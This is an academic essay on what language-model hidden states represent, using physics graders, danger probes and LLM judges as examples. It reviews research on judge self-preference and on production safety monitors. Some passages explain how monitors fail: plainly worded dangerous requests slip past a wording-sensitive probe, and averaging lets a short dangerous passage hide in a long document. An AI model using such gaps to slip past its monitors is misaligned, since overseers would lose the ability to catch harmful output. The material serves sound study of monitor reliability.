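Harding also lets an investigator's interests determine the task, but without a theory of what artefacts are for. She treats a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and whoever wants an explanation chooses both. Her three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) all apply relative to that task. She offers them as building blocks that different theories can share, and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient.

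Suppose a university uses a chat model to mark physics answers as right or wrong. The task is a set of answers, and the measure of goodness is agreement with an answer key. To test for information, researchers train a probe for correctness and measure its average loss L on new answers. Harding points out that this gives a lower bound on the information:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the answers are right, H(Z) is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits would show that the hidden states carry at least 0.6 bits of information about correctness.

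To test for use, researchers reduce the state's information about correctness, leave the rest of the state alone, and see whether the marks get worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the state, so Harding uses probes to represent the ways they might do it. An intervention counts as reducing the information only if it makes every plausible and successful probe less certain. For example, if a probe gave "right" a probability of 0.95 before the intervention and 0.5 after, its uncertainty rose from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

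Removing information about one property while leaving the rest intact is difficult because one state can carry information about several properties. If right answers tend to be long, an intervention meant to remove information about correctness may also remove information about length. If the grader then marked less accurately, that would not show whether it had been using correctness or length.

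Harding describes two ways a state can be wrong. The earlier layers may process an answer badly, or the inputs may change so that a process that used to work no longer does. The second would happen if the university developed its grader on first-year answers and then gave it research papers. Philosophers close to Neander usually deny that a change in the inputs can by itself make a state misrepresent.

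Because the investigator chooses the task, the same hidden state may represent correctness relative to marking but not relative to another task. Yetman objects in *Representation in large language models* that this makes the explanations less general. He compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which helps to explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they would get between any other two points in the city. Likewise, a state that represents correctness should help to explain what the model does whenever correctness matters, whether it is marking, tutoring or checking its own work.

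Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature, though he doesn't claim that each is necessary. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The causal condition excludes information that plays no part in producing the behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

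Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surrounding conditions don't disturb it, even changes that never occur in practice. Robustness is probably the most demanding condition for the physics grader. Adding true but irrelevant sentences to a wrong answer should leave the mark unchanged, while moving a decimal point in a right answer should lower it. A state that tracked only length would fail both tests, so Yetman's conditions would give no reason to count it as representing correctness, even if length had predicted correctness well in earlier exams. They also call for testing the state on tasks other than marking, which Harding's criteria don't require.

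Yetman also rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. On his reading, Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. But a traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right.

Harding can accept both examples because she treats misrepresentation as one source of failure, and her criterion requires only that a state could be wrong. Yetman allows that representations can be wrong and denies only that a test for representation has to check for this. We still need that check to tell whether a grader's wrong mark came from a mistaken state or from misuse of an accurate one.

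### What it would take for a grader to believe its verdict

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a higher standard because they want to know when a model has something like a belief. They look for an internal state that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They argue that such a state could exist even though training never aimed at truth. Humans are partly the product of evolution, which favoured reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful.

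They judge a candidate state by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which are matters of degree. For the physics grader, the relevant belief is that a student's answer is right.

- Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about questions with settled answers.
- Coherence requires it to assign opposite values to "the answer is right" and "the answer is not right", and the same value to two answers that differ only in phrasing.
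- Uniformity requires a single method of reading the state to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on mechanics also works on optics and preferably on history.
- Use requires the state to guide the mark, so that pushing it from true to false turns a pass into a fail.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein gives evidence that accuracy alone is too weak to show what a state represents. They examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect whether a model took sentences to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were detecting something that coincided with truth in sentences without "not".

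Coherence doesn't solve the problem either, because other properties have the same logical structure as truth. One of their examples is "most Westerners believe it". Acceptance by the scientific community also coincides with truth on any question settled enough to go into a test set. A grader that tracked scientific acceptance would mark school physics well, but it might go wrong when refereeing new research, where a result can be true before anyone accepts it.

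The evidence on uniformity is mildly discouraging. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that models seemed to encode truth along different directions even for positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because saying that a model represents truth would not be useful if researchers had to look in a new place for every sentence, even if the model as a whole somehow tracked truth. Their standard therefore depends partly on what researchers can measure, whereas deployment functions depend on what people want from the system. They consider a separate criterion of misrepresentation redundant, because a state that assigns truth values can always assign the wrong one.

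### One state with two users

The main difficulty for views based on present use is that people can use one thing in several ways. Suppose two firms rent the same model and rely on the same hidden state, which responds to alarming words. One firm uses it to block dangerous requests, and the other, a publisher, uses it to decide which manuscripts need a warning about violent language. The text "How can I kill a Python process?" activates the state, which seems to be wrong about danger for the first firm but is right about wording for the publisher. The provider could even run the text through the model once and send the result to both firms, in which case the same activation would be both wrong and right.

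This need not be a contradiction, because the same reading can be wrong for one use and right for another. Air pressure falls with height, so hikers can use a barometer to measure altitude. When a storm lowers the pressure, the barometer gives a hiker too high an altitude but still gives a weather forecaster the true pressure. Harding's account already makes correctness relative to a use, and Williams could do the same by tying each deployment function to a particular deployment.

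The reply does not answer Yetman's complaint. The state responded to "kill" for the same reason in both firms, so a content that differs between the firms cannot be that reason. A defender of deployment functions could keep a single content by following the Roman example more closely and asking how the state contributes. The state helps both firms by registering alarming words, so it represents alarming words for both, just as the minerals formed plates whether the Romans built a harbour or a breakwater. But then the filter's false alarm is an error only in the filter as a whole, not in the state.

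A defender of deployment functions has to choose between these replies. The single content seems more useful to someone repairing the filter, because she can infer from it that plainly worded requests will get through. "It represents danger for us" mainly restates what the firm wanted from the filter.

A related worry is that a tool might misrepresent something it never tracked. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine companies using language models to interview job candidates. Suppose one company uses such a model to detect lies, and the internal state that produces its verdicts responds only to hesitant phrasing, which liars and honest candidates use equally often. The company's purpose gives the system the function of detecting lies, but it would be strange to conclude that the state represents hesitant, honest candidates as liars, since nothing in the model is related to lying.

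Williams has a good reply, because on his definition a component has a function only if it contributes to the system's job. Hesitant phrasing doesn't help to detect lies, so it isn't the state's function to carry information about them. The system fails at its job, but none of its states misrepresents anyone as a liar.

The reply is harder to defend when a bad tool is slightly better than chance. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates lie, and that the state is on for 275 of the 500 liars and 225 of the 500 honest candidates. It is right about 550 people and carries about 0.007 bits of information about lying. If that counts as a contribution, the state acquires the function of tracking lies and misrepresents 450 people. Requiring a minimum contribution would avoid this, and Harding's test already includes a threshold for a probe's loss. But where to set the threshold is a matter of choice,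 so whether a state near the threshold represents anything about lying is also a matter of choice.

### A frozen model with a danger probe

Suppose a company keeps a chat model's weights fixed and trains a linear probe on requests labelled as dangerous or safe. The probe relies on a hidden state that responds to alarming wording. Prediction training favoured this state because wording helps to predict how people will reply. Someone then asks for help making a poison, using words that aren't alarming. The state's activation stays low, so the probe's weighted sum stays below its threshold and the request gets through.

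On the selected-function view, the hidden state is not in error, because it represents alarming wording and the request contains none. The error first appears in the sum computed by the probe, which was trained on danger labels. On the deployment view, the model and the probe together form a monitor that people use to catch danger. If the hidden state's role in that monitor is to carry information about danger, it has misrepresented a dangerous request as harmless, even though training the probe did not change the state. The views also differ on whether attaching or removing the probe changes what the state represents.

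| What is in question | Content on the selected-function view | Content on the deployment view |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before the company adds the probe | Alarming wording | Depends on how the state helps the chatbot |
| Hidden state while the probe is in use | Alarming wording | Danger, for the monitor |
| Hidden state after the company removes the probe | Alarming wording | No longer danger |
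| The probe's sum while it is in use | Danger | Danger |

The entry "Danger, for the monitor" depends on how we describe what the state contributes. If it contributes by registering alarming words, then it has the same content on both views while the probe is in use, though for different reasons. When the company runs the probe on live conversations, the same state may also help the chatbot write its reply, so on the deployment view it may have two functions at once.

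The two views agree that the probe's sum represents danger, because the labels that trained it and the purpose it now serves both concern danger. They would disagree again if the company sold the probe to the publisher as a detector of violent language. The sum would still represent danger on the selected-function view, but on the deployment view it would now have the function of tracking violent language.

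Before deciding what the hidden state represents, supporters of both views would want to rewrite dangerous requests in plain words, changing nothing else, and see whether the state still responded. If it did so reliably, supporters of the deployment view would say it represented danger for as long as the company used it to catch danger. Supporters of the selected-function view would also require that earlier training had favoured the state because it tracked danger.

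## A mathematical result on why word prediction helps classification

A probe can detect danger from a frozen model's hidden states only if those states already carry information about danger. It isn't obvious why they would, since the model learns to predict text without any danger labels. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved that for one class of tasks, a model that predicts text well enough must supply the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier can use. They start by observing that many classification tasks can be recast as questions about which words would come next.

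### Classification as completion

One way to sort film reviews into positive and negative is to compare how likely ":)" and ":(" are to follow each review. But after a complete sentence, most of the probability goes to words that begin a new sentence, such as "The", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. Saunshi and colleagues therefore add "This movie is" to the end of the review, which makes adjectives such as "great" and "terrible" much more likely to come next. For news articles, they add "This article is about".

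A linear classifier can use these probabilities to label the review as positive or negative. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, which is positive for "great", negative for "terrible" and zero for words that don't indicate the reviewer's opinion. It then multiplies each word's probability by its weight, adds up the results, and labels the review positive if the sum is above zero. A linear probe does the same with the numbers in a hidden state.

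Saunshi and colleagues tested this on sentences from film reviews with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A classifier given the model's probabilities for at most 30 tokens, including "boring" and "fantastic", was right 82.6% of the time, and 85.4% when the prompt followed each sentence. With only the probabilities of the two emoticons and no prompt, it was right 78.7% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the model's final hidden state reached 87.5% without the prompt, so the probabilities of a few well-chosen words contain much, but not all, of the information a probe can find.

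### Excess loss and natural tasks

Let s be the text so far and w a possible next word. The true next-word distribution, p\*(w | s), gives the probability that w follows s in the kind of text the model trains on. The model's own distribution is p(w | s). "True" here means accurate about what people write, even if what they write is false. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most writers hadn't heard, p\* would still favour "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is".

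Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. In the Polish example, a model that matched the frequencies exactly still had an average loss of 0.10. The excess loss, ε, is the part that a perfect predictor would avoid:

ε = average over s of Σ p\*(w | s) ln [p\*(w | s) / p(w | s)]

The sum is over all words w. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the Polish sentence, the excess loss is zero for the model that matched the frequencies and about 3.74 for the model that reversed them.

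For the classification task, each text has a label y, which is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A classifier that gives word w the weight v(w) computes the score

v · p\* = Σ v(w) p\*(w | s)

One measure of its mistakes is the hinge loss, which equals 1 − y × score, or zero if that is negative. Every wrong verdict has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is at least the share of wrong verdicts. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, achieves an average loss of at most τ when applied to the true distribution.

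The limit B matters because a classifier that relies on rare words needs large weights. Suppose that after a good review and the prompt "This movie is", the word "great" has a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.01. The classifier must give them weights of 20 and −20 to reach a score of 1. In an informal calculation, Saunshi and colleagues find that B is roughly one divided by the total probability of the words that indicate the class. This may explain why prompts help, since a prompt like this one makes those words more likely and so allows smaller weights.

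### From good prediction to a small added loss

The theorem states that if a model has an excess loss of at most ε and a task is (τ, B)-natural, then the best linear classifier on the model's own probabilities has an average loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the training text covers the task's text. It equals 1 when the two have the same distribution.

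The proof takes the weights that work on the true distribution and limits how much worse they can do on the model's distribution. Replacing p\* with p changes the score by v · (p − p\*), and the loss cannot change by more than the score does. The average added loss is therefore at most the average size of this change, which in turn is at most the square root of its average square:

added loss ≤ √(average over task text of [v · (p − p\*)]²)

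This average is over the task's text, whereas ε is an average over training text. γ is defined as the largest number for which every text is at least γ times as probable in the training distribution as in the task. An average of squares over task text is therefore at most 1/γ times the same average over training text.

It remains to connect the change in score with the excess loss. Since no weight is larger than B,

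|v · (p − p\*)| ≤ B Σ |p(w | s) − p\*(w | s)|

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the sum on the right to at most √(2 KL). The squared change in score is therefore at most 2B² KL, and its average over training text is at most 2B²ε. Dividing this bound by γ and taking the square root gives the added term in the theorem.

If B = 1, ε = 0.02 and γ = 1, the added loss is at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. If τ is 0.05, the total loss is at most 0.25, so the best classifier gets at most a quarter of its classifications wrong.

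An invented example with a two-word vocabulary shows that the added loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose that after a mildly favourable review the true probabilities are 0.6 for "great" and 0.4 for "terrible", while the model gives each word 0.5. The KL divergence is only about 0.02. With weights of 1 for "great" and −1 for "terrible", the true distribution gives a score of 0.2, but the model's gives 0, which favours neither class.

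The theorem guarantees much less under more realistic conditions. When B = 1, a score can approach 1 only if almost all the probability falls on words that indicate the class. With B = 20, as in the example of rarer adjectives, the same ε allows an added loss of 4. That guarantees nothing, because a classifier that scores every review 0 has a hinge loss of only 1. Reducing the added loss to 0.2 again would require an ε of 0.00005.

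A mismatch between training text and task text has a similar effect. If the task's text makes up a thousandth of the training text, all of the model's excess loss might fall on that thousandth, where it would average 1,000ε. Saunshi and colleagues think errors are probably spread more evenly in practice. They prove a stronger version of the result that replaces γ with a coefficient reflecting where the model's errors fall, and this coefficient is close to 1 if the errors are about the same everywhere. Even errors seem a reasonable hope for film reviews, but less so for a danger filter, because attackers look for phrasings the model handles badly.

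### From probabilities to hidden states

A probe reads hidden states, whereas the theorem so far concerns output probabilities. A language model computes these probabilities from its final hidden state h, using a vector φ(w) for each word:

p(w | s) = exp(h · φ(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(h · φ(w)) over the whole vocabulary. It follows that "great" is more probable than "terrible" exactly when h · (φ(great) − φ(terrible)) is above zero. A linear probe can make that comparison perfectly. Weighted sums over many words are harder, because the exponential function is not linear.

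Saunshi and colleagues deal with this by averaging the word vectors, weighting each by the probability the model gives that word. They prove the same bound for linear classifiers on this average if the task's word weights are a linear function of the word vectors, so that words with similar vectors get similar weights. Here ε measures how far the model falls short of the best model with the same word vectors. They also show that the average is a linear function of h if ln Z is a quadratic function of h, which would be roughly true if the word vectors were scattered like samples from a normal distribution. A probe on h could then do anything a linear classifier on the average could.

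The assumption about ln Z seemed to fit GPT-2 well, but the linear relation it implies held only weakly. Depending on the set of texts, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average vector's squared length unexplained. Classifiers trained on the hidden states also usually did better than those trained on the averages, which the theory doesn't explain. The argument concerns only the final hidden state, so it doesn't cover a probe on a middle layer, such as the one McKenzie and colleagues used.

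Nobody can calculate ε for a real model, because nobody knows the true distribution of text. Saunshi and colleagues could still check how classification loss varies with prediction loss. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on film and product reviews, and at intervals measured the prediction loss and the loss of a sentiment classifier on the averaged word vectors. A square-root curve fitted the results. This is modest support, since they chose three constants to make the curve fit, and an upper bound does not require the losses to follow any particular curve.

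Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a bound for linear probes on the learned hidden state without assuming that ln Z is quadratic. The task is to label the token at a given position using only its context, as when "traveled to" suggests that a place name comes next. The proof assumes instead that words favouring the same label appear in similar contexts. Accurate prediction then gives those words similar vectors, so a probe can treat them as a group. The theorem limits how many more errors a probe makes than the best possible classifier:

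extra errors ≤ C · (a/n + 2ε/ρ + D⁴R⁴/16 + cδ)^((β+1)/(β+2))

n is the number of labelled examples, ρ is the least evidence about the labels that any context provides, D measures the spread of the vectors for words favouring the same label, and R is the greatest length of a hidden state. The exponent depends on β, which is larger when there are fewer close calls, and C, a and c are constants. The term δ measures how badly the evidence from likely next words fits the correct labels. More labelled examples reduce only the first term, so the bound stays high if next words are a poor guide to the labels.

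Wang also assumes that the task's contexts have the same distribution as the training text, so the result does not cover tasks whose text differs from the training text. The accompanying simulation used an artificial language with 48 tokens. Neither the theorem nor the simulation deals with labels for whole requests or essays, which most filters and graders have to judge.

### Information about labels and about wording

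Of the three claims about a state, that it carries information, that the system uses it and that the state has the function of carrying it, these theorems support only the first. The bound of Saunshi, Malladi and Arora can even be combined with Harding's formula. If the classifier's loss is the logistic loss, meaning −ln of the probability it gives to the correct label, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − τ − √(2B²ε / γ)

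In Harding's notation, Z is the property that the labels record, not the sum over the vocabulary. If half the reviews are positive, H(Z) is ln 2, or about 0.69. With τ = 0.35 and an added loss of 0.2, the final hidden state carries at least 0.69 − 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.14 nats of information about the label, or about 0.2 bits. This bound doesn't depend on the assumption about the logarithm of the vocabulary sum, because the model computes its probabilities from the final hidden state, so that state must carry at least as much information about the label as the probabilities do.

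The review also carries at least that much information, since the model computed everything from it. The theorem's more interesting result is that a weighted sum is enough to extract the information from the model's output. Extracting it from the raw text alone might take a far more complicated classifier.

The result depends on next words revealing the label. Suppose a task has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, all in plain words, and people would reply to both kinds in the same way. The true next-word distributions are then identical, so any weights give both kinds the same score and the average hinge loss is at least 1. This is true even when ε is zero, so better prediction cannot help. The model's hidden states might still separate the two kinds of request for some other reason, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

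A small τ doesn't show that the information is specifically about danger either. Even if people's replies depended only on a request's wording, words of protest would still identify danger in any collection where danger and alarming wording usually occur together. The task could then count as natural for that collection with a fairly small τ.

### Use and function

The theorem shows that good weights exist for classifying text from the model's probabilities, but someone still has to find them, usually from labelled examples. A prompted model's written reply may not follow those weights. After "This movie is", a model might give "great" four times the probability of "terrible" and still write "a", because "a" is more probable than either. Comparing the probabilities of two chosen continuations, as McKenzie and colleagues did for high-stakes conversations, is closer to what the theorem describes,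 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will work.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that prediction training leads a model to adapt to its context, and that its performance on a task presented there is mathematically tied to the range of tasks in its training text. This gives some reason to expect a prompted model to do better on familiar kinds of task, but it doesn't identify which hidden states produce the reply.

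The bound of Saunshi, Malladi and Arora also does not depend on how the model got its probabilities. It holds for both a neural network and a table of word counts, so supporters of selected functions and supporters of deployment functions could both accept it.

The theorem gives supporters of selected functions some reason to expect that prediction training favoured task-relevant information, since a model can't predict well without it when the task is natural and the added loss is small. But the proof treats the model as a single function from text to probabilities, so it doesn't show which hidden state carried the information during training or why that state persisted.

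## Errors of graders and monitors in use

A repurposed model's mistakes are evidence about what information it relies on, while the theorems about prediction training show only what information it has available. Good essays tend to be fluent and easy to predict, so a grader that tracked quality would usually agree with one that tracked how familiar the text was. The two graders would disagree about good essays in unusual prose and about fluent essays that are wrong.

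*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing graders with some edits that should change the verdict and others that should not, much as Yetman's robustness condition would test the physics grader. Agreement with human labels is a weaker test, since Chen and colleagues found that classifiers using only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

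### Self-preference and predictable text

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the text's n tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A language model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. A grader that gave higher scores to familiar, low-perplexity text would therefore overrate its own answers, an error known as self-preference.

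Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this error in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They had eight of the models grade the same pairs, showed each pair in both orders, and used the human votes to control for quality. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight, and three models slightly underrated their own answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about seven of every eight pairs, so the 278 it lost were unusual, and it may have misjudged some of them for reasons unrelated to authorship.

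To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six graders tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not they had written one of the answers. This suggests that self-preference is a side effect of a preference for familiar text. But the test left out GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

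### Controls for real quality

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) examined whether graders favour related models. They collected 9,312 judgments using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no model judged its own answers. A Qwen grader that prefers Qwen's answers may simply be right, since those were the best of the four, so they compared how different graders treated the same family's answers. Yi's answers, the weakest, received 49.7% support from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the other graders. Across the four families, answers received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the others, and this gap did not shrink when the analysis included human verdicts on quality.

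Related answers were also more predictable to the graders, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for unrelated ones. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. Their human control was noisy, as the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

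Quality is easier to establish when a program can check it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether pieces of code passed particular tests, and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5's own code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that it had passed 128 of them (38%). For code by unrelated models, the figure was under 2%. Some of this gap arises because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. Most of the other graders showed far less bias, and a few showed none.

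Pombal and colleagues also compared texts of similar predictability, using the nine graders whose weights are public. Among the most predictable quarter of the code, these graders were 1.48 times as likely to excuse their own failures as those of unrelated models. If predictability alone explained this leniency, the ratio should have been close to 1, as it was for instruction-following (0.94) and medical advice (1.03). However, predictability may still have varied within that quarter. Recognizing their own code may also make graders more lenient. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a grader identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify.

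A grader may also overrate its own wrong answers because it can't detect that they are wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance of being the better of two, and the substitutes about 42%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were almost equal. Over 37,448 pairs from several tasks, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

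This result is stronger evidence against authorship as the cause than against familiarity. The substitutes also came from language models, and Roytburg and colleagues did not match them for perplexity, so a grader that favored familiar text might have overrated both the substitutes and its own text.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having each of ten models repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, and excluded two graders that hardly varied their scores, the advantage was 0.003 points. They take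 this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, since each model had recognisable habits of selection. But a familiar choice of sentences is different from predictable wording, and they did not measure perplexity.

Other recent results also conflict on whether graders favor their own answers or those of models in the same family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in three model families after controlling for differences in quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader of a set of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did.

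Comparisons between languages make it unlikely that graders respond only to how familiar a text is. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a grader's preference and the difference in log perplexity, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the grader was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that graders gave higher scores to text in languages with less training data, the opposite of what a preference for familiar text would produce. Within a single language, less predictable text tended to get lower scores in chat tasks, but the relationship varied by type of task.

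The errors are therefore consistent with a grader that responds to quality and to several other things, including predictability, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Such a grader is least reliable when it compares answers of similar quality. The 6.7-point advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models at the top of AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot ranking, though the two measures are not the same.

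### Grading without a reference answer

Many graders have no answer key. In one prompt from *VerifyBench* (2025), the grader is given a maths problem and a proposed solution, and must analyse both and decide whether the solution is correct. An obvious way to do this is to solve the problem and compare the answers. A prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) explicitly requires this, although it also supplies a reference answer.

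A grader that works only by agreement checks whether an answer matches its own, not whether it is correct. Suppose a grader can solve 800 of 1,000 problems, and a student solves 70% of those 800 and 70% of the other 200. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time.

| Case | Number | Grader's verdict | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 560 | Right | Yes |
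| Only the grader is right | 240 | Wrong | Yes |
| Only the student is right | 140 | Wrong | No |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 30 | Wrong | Yes |
| Both are wrong, with the same answer | 30 | Right | No |

The grader is correct in 830 cases, including every problem it can solve but only 30 of the 200 it can't. A grader with a noisy state for correctness might also do worse on hard problems, but noise would not make it reject nearly every right answer that differed from its own.

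If this grader marked its own work and solved each problem the same way again, it would pass all 200 of its wrong answers. This would look like extreme self-preference, even though neither authorship nor familiarity influenced the grades. Repeating the same errors does not seem to explain all the self-preference that researchers have found. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the grader's own, they got similar results, though with more statistical uncertainty.

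In practice, a grader's errors do depend on its own ability. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists particularly on items the grader gets wrong, and recommends stronger graders that reason in writing before they decide. But Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning helped inconsistently and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

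A grader with an answer key should not need to agree with the key, but its own beliefs can still interfere. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies such errors in question answering, where the grader is told to judge each answer against the supplied reference. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the key reflected this, a grader that had learned "Warsaw" might still reject the answer "Kraków". It would then fail the task it was given, even if its internal states still represented what it had learned about capitals.

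### Monitors in production

Companies that run monitors on live conversations report the monitors' errors differently, because nobody labels most of the traffic. Anthropic calls its monitors for Claude models Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules (a "constitution") from which it generated their training examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations if the figure means percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It withstood attacks reserved for testing, some of which used strategies new to the classifiers.

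The successor to that system uses hidden states as well as text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The oldest has separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and the next has a single classifier for the whole exchange. The third design and the production version both work in two stages. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's hidden states, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the exchange. Anthropic found this version the most robust and the cheapest to run, with a refusal rate it considered acceptable.

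This arrangement resembles one that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, which paired a probe with a prompted model. In both systems, a verdict may therefore depend on the states of two models with different training histories. Anthropic trained its separate classifier to detect forbidden content, whereas the prompted model in Google DeepMind's study was not trained to give verdicts. One model's states might match the task even if the other's did not.

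A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic is good for users, but it is weak evidence about whether a monitor detects danger or only alarming wording. If 0.4% of ordinary requests were harmless but contained alarming words, a monitor that tracked only wording would wrongly block that 0.4%, about the same as the increase in refusals Anthropic measured. Requests that separate danger from wording are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains few of them.

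A large share of false alarms among a monitor's flags is equally weak evidence that it tracks the wrong property. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.38% of the rest, it raises about 3,800 false alarms. Only about 2% of its flags are correct, even though its internal state may track danger with very little noise. Missed dangerous requests are harder to count because they leave no flag to check. Anthropic estimates them by having people search for weaknesses and counting the serious ones they find per thousand queries.

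Probes are known to have difficulty with long inputs, and one reason is that averaging can dilute a short dangerous passage. Suppose a probe scores each token and flags the text if the average score is above zero. A dangerous passage of 50 tokens scores 4 per token, and harmless text scores −1 per token. If the passage appears in a request of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the request. If the same passage opens a document of 5,000 tokens, the average is −0.95 and the probe does not flag the document.

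The hidden states for the passage are identical in both cases, because each state depends only on the text up to that point. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the passage, but a long harmless document would have more chances to raise a false alarm. If each stretch of 100 tokens independently had a 0.1% chance of raising one, a 10,000-token document would have about a 9.5% chance.

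### States, readings and prompts

The probe in this example misses the long document because of how it combines its scores, so the miss is not evidence that the hidden states fail to match the task. Errors in reading out a model's states also affect models that answer in words. Zhao and colleagues, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), found that base models used as classifiers favour label words that are common in ordinary text or appeared near the end of the prompt. They estimated this bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and rescaled the label probabilities to cancel it.

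Suppose a model gives "sport" 0.7 and "business" 0.3 when there is no article in the prompt. For an article about a merger, it gives "sport" 0.6 and "business" 0.4, so its answer is "sport". Dividing each probability by its value for the empty input gives 0.86 for "sport" and 1.33 for "business", which changes the answer to "business". On a set of news articles, a correction of this kind raised the accuracy of a model with 175 billion weights from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples, the gain was smaller, from 79.1% to 84.3%. The correction doesn't change the model's weights or hidden states, so they already contained the information needed for the more accurate answers.

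Those results come from old base models, so current chat models may not have label biases of the same size. But related biases persist. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) addresses graders' preference for particular scores regardless of the text being graded. It estimates this preference by asking the model for random numbers, then corrects for it, much as Zhao and colleagues did with empty inputs.

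The order of the answers can matter even more. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and for Gemma the figure was 78.8%. Random inconsistency cannot easily explain so many reversals, because a grader that picks a given answer with probability p, whatever the order, would change its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Gemma's figure suggests that the order of the answers often decided its verdict.

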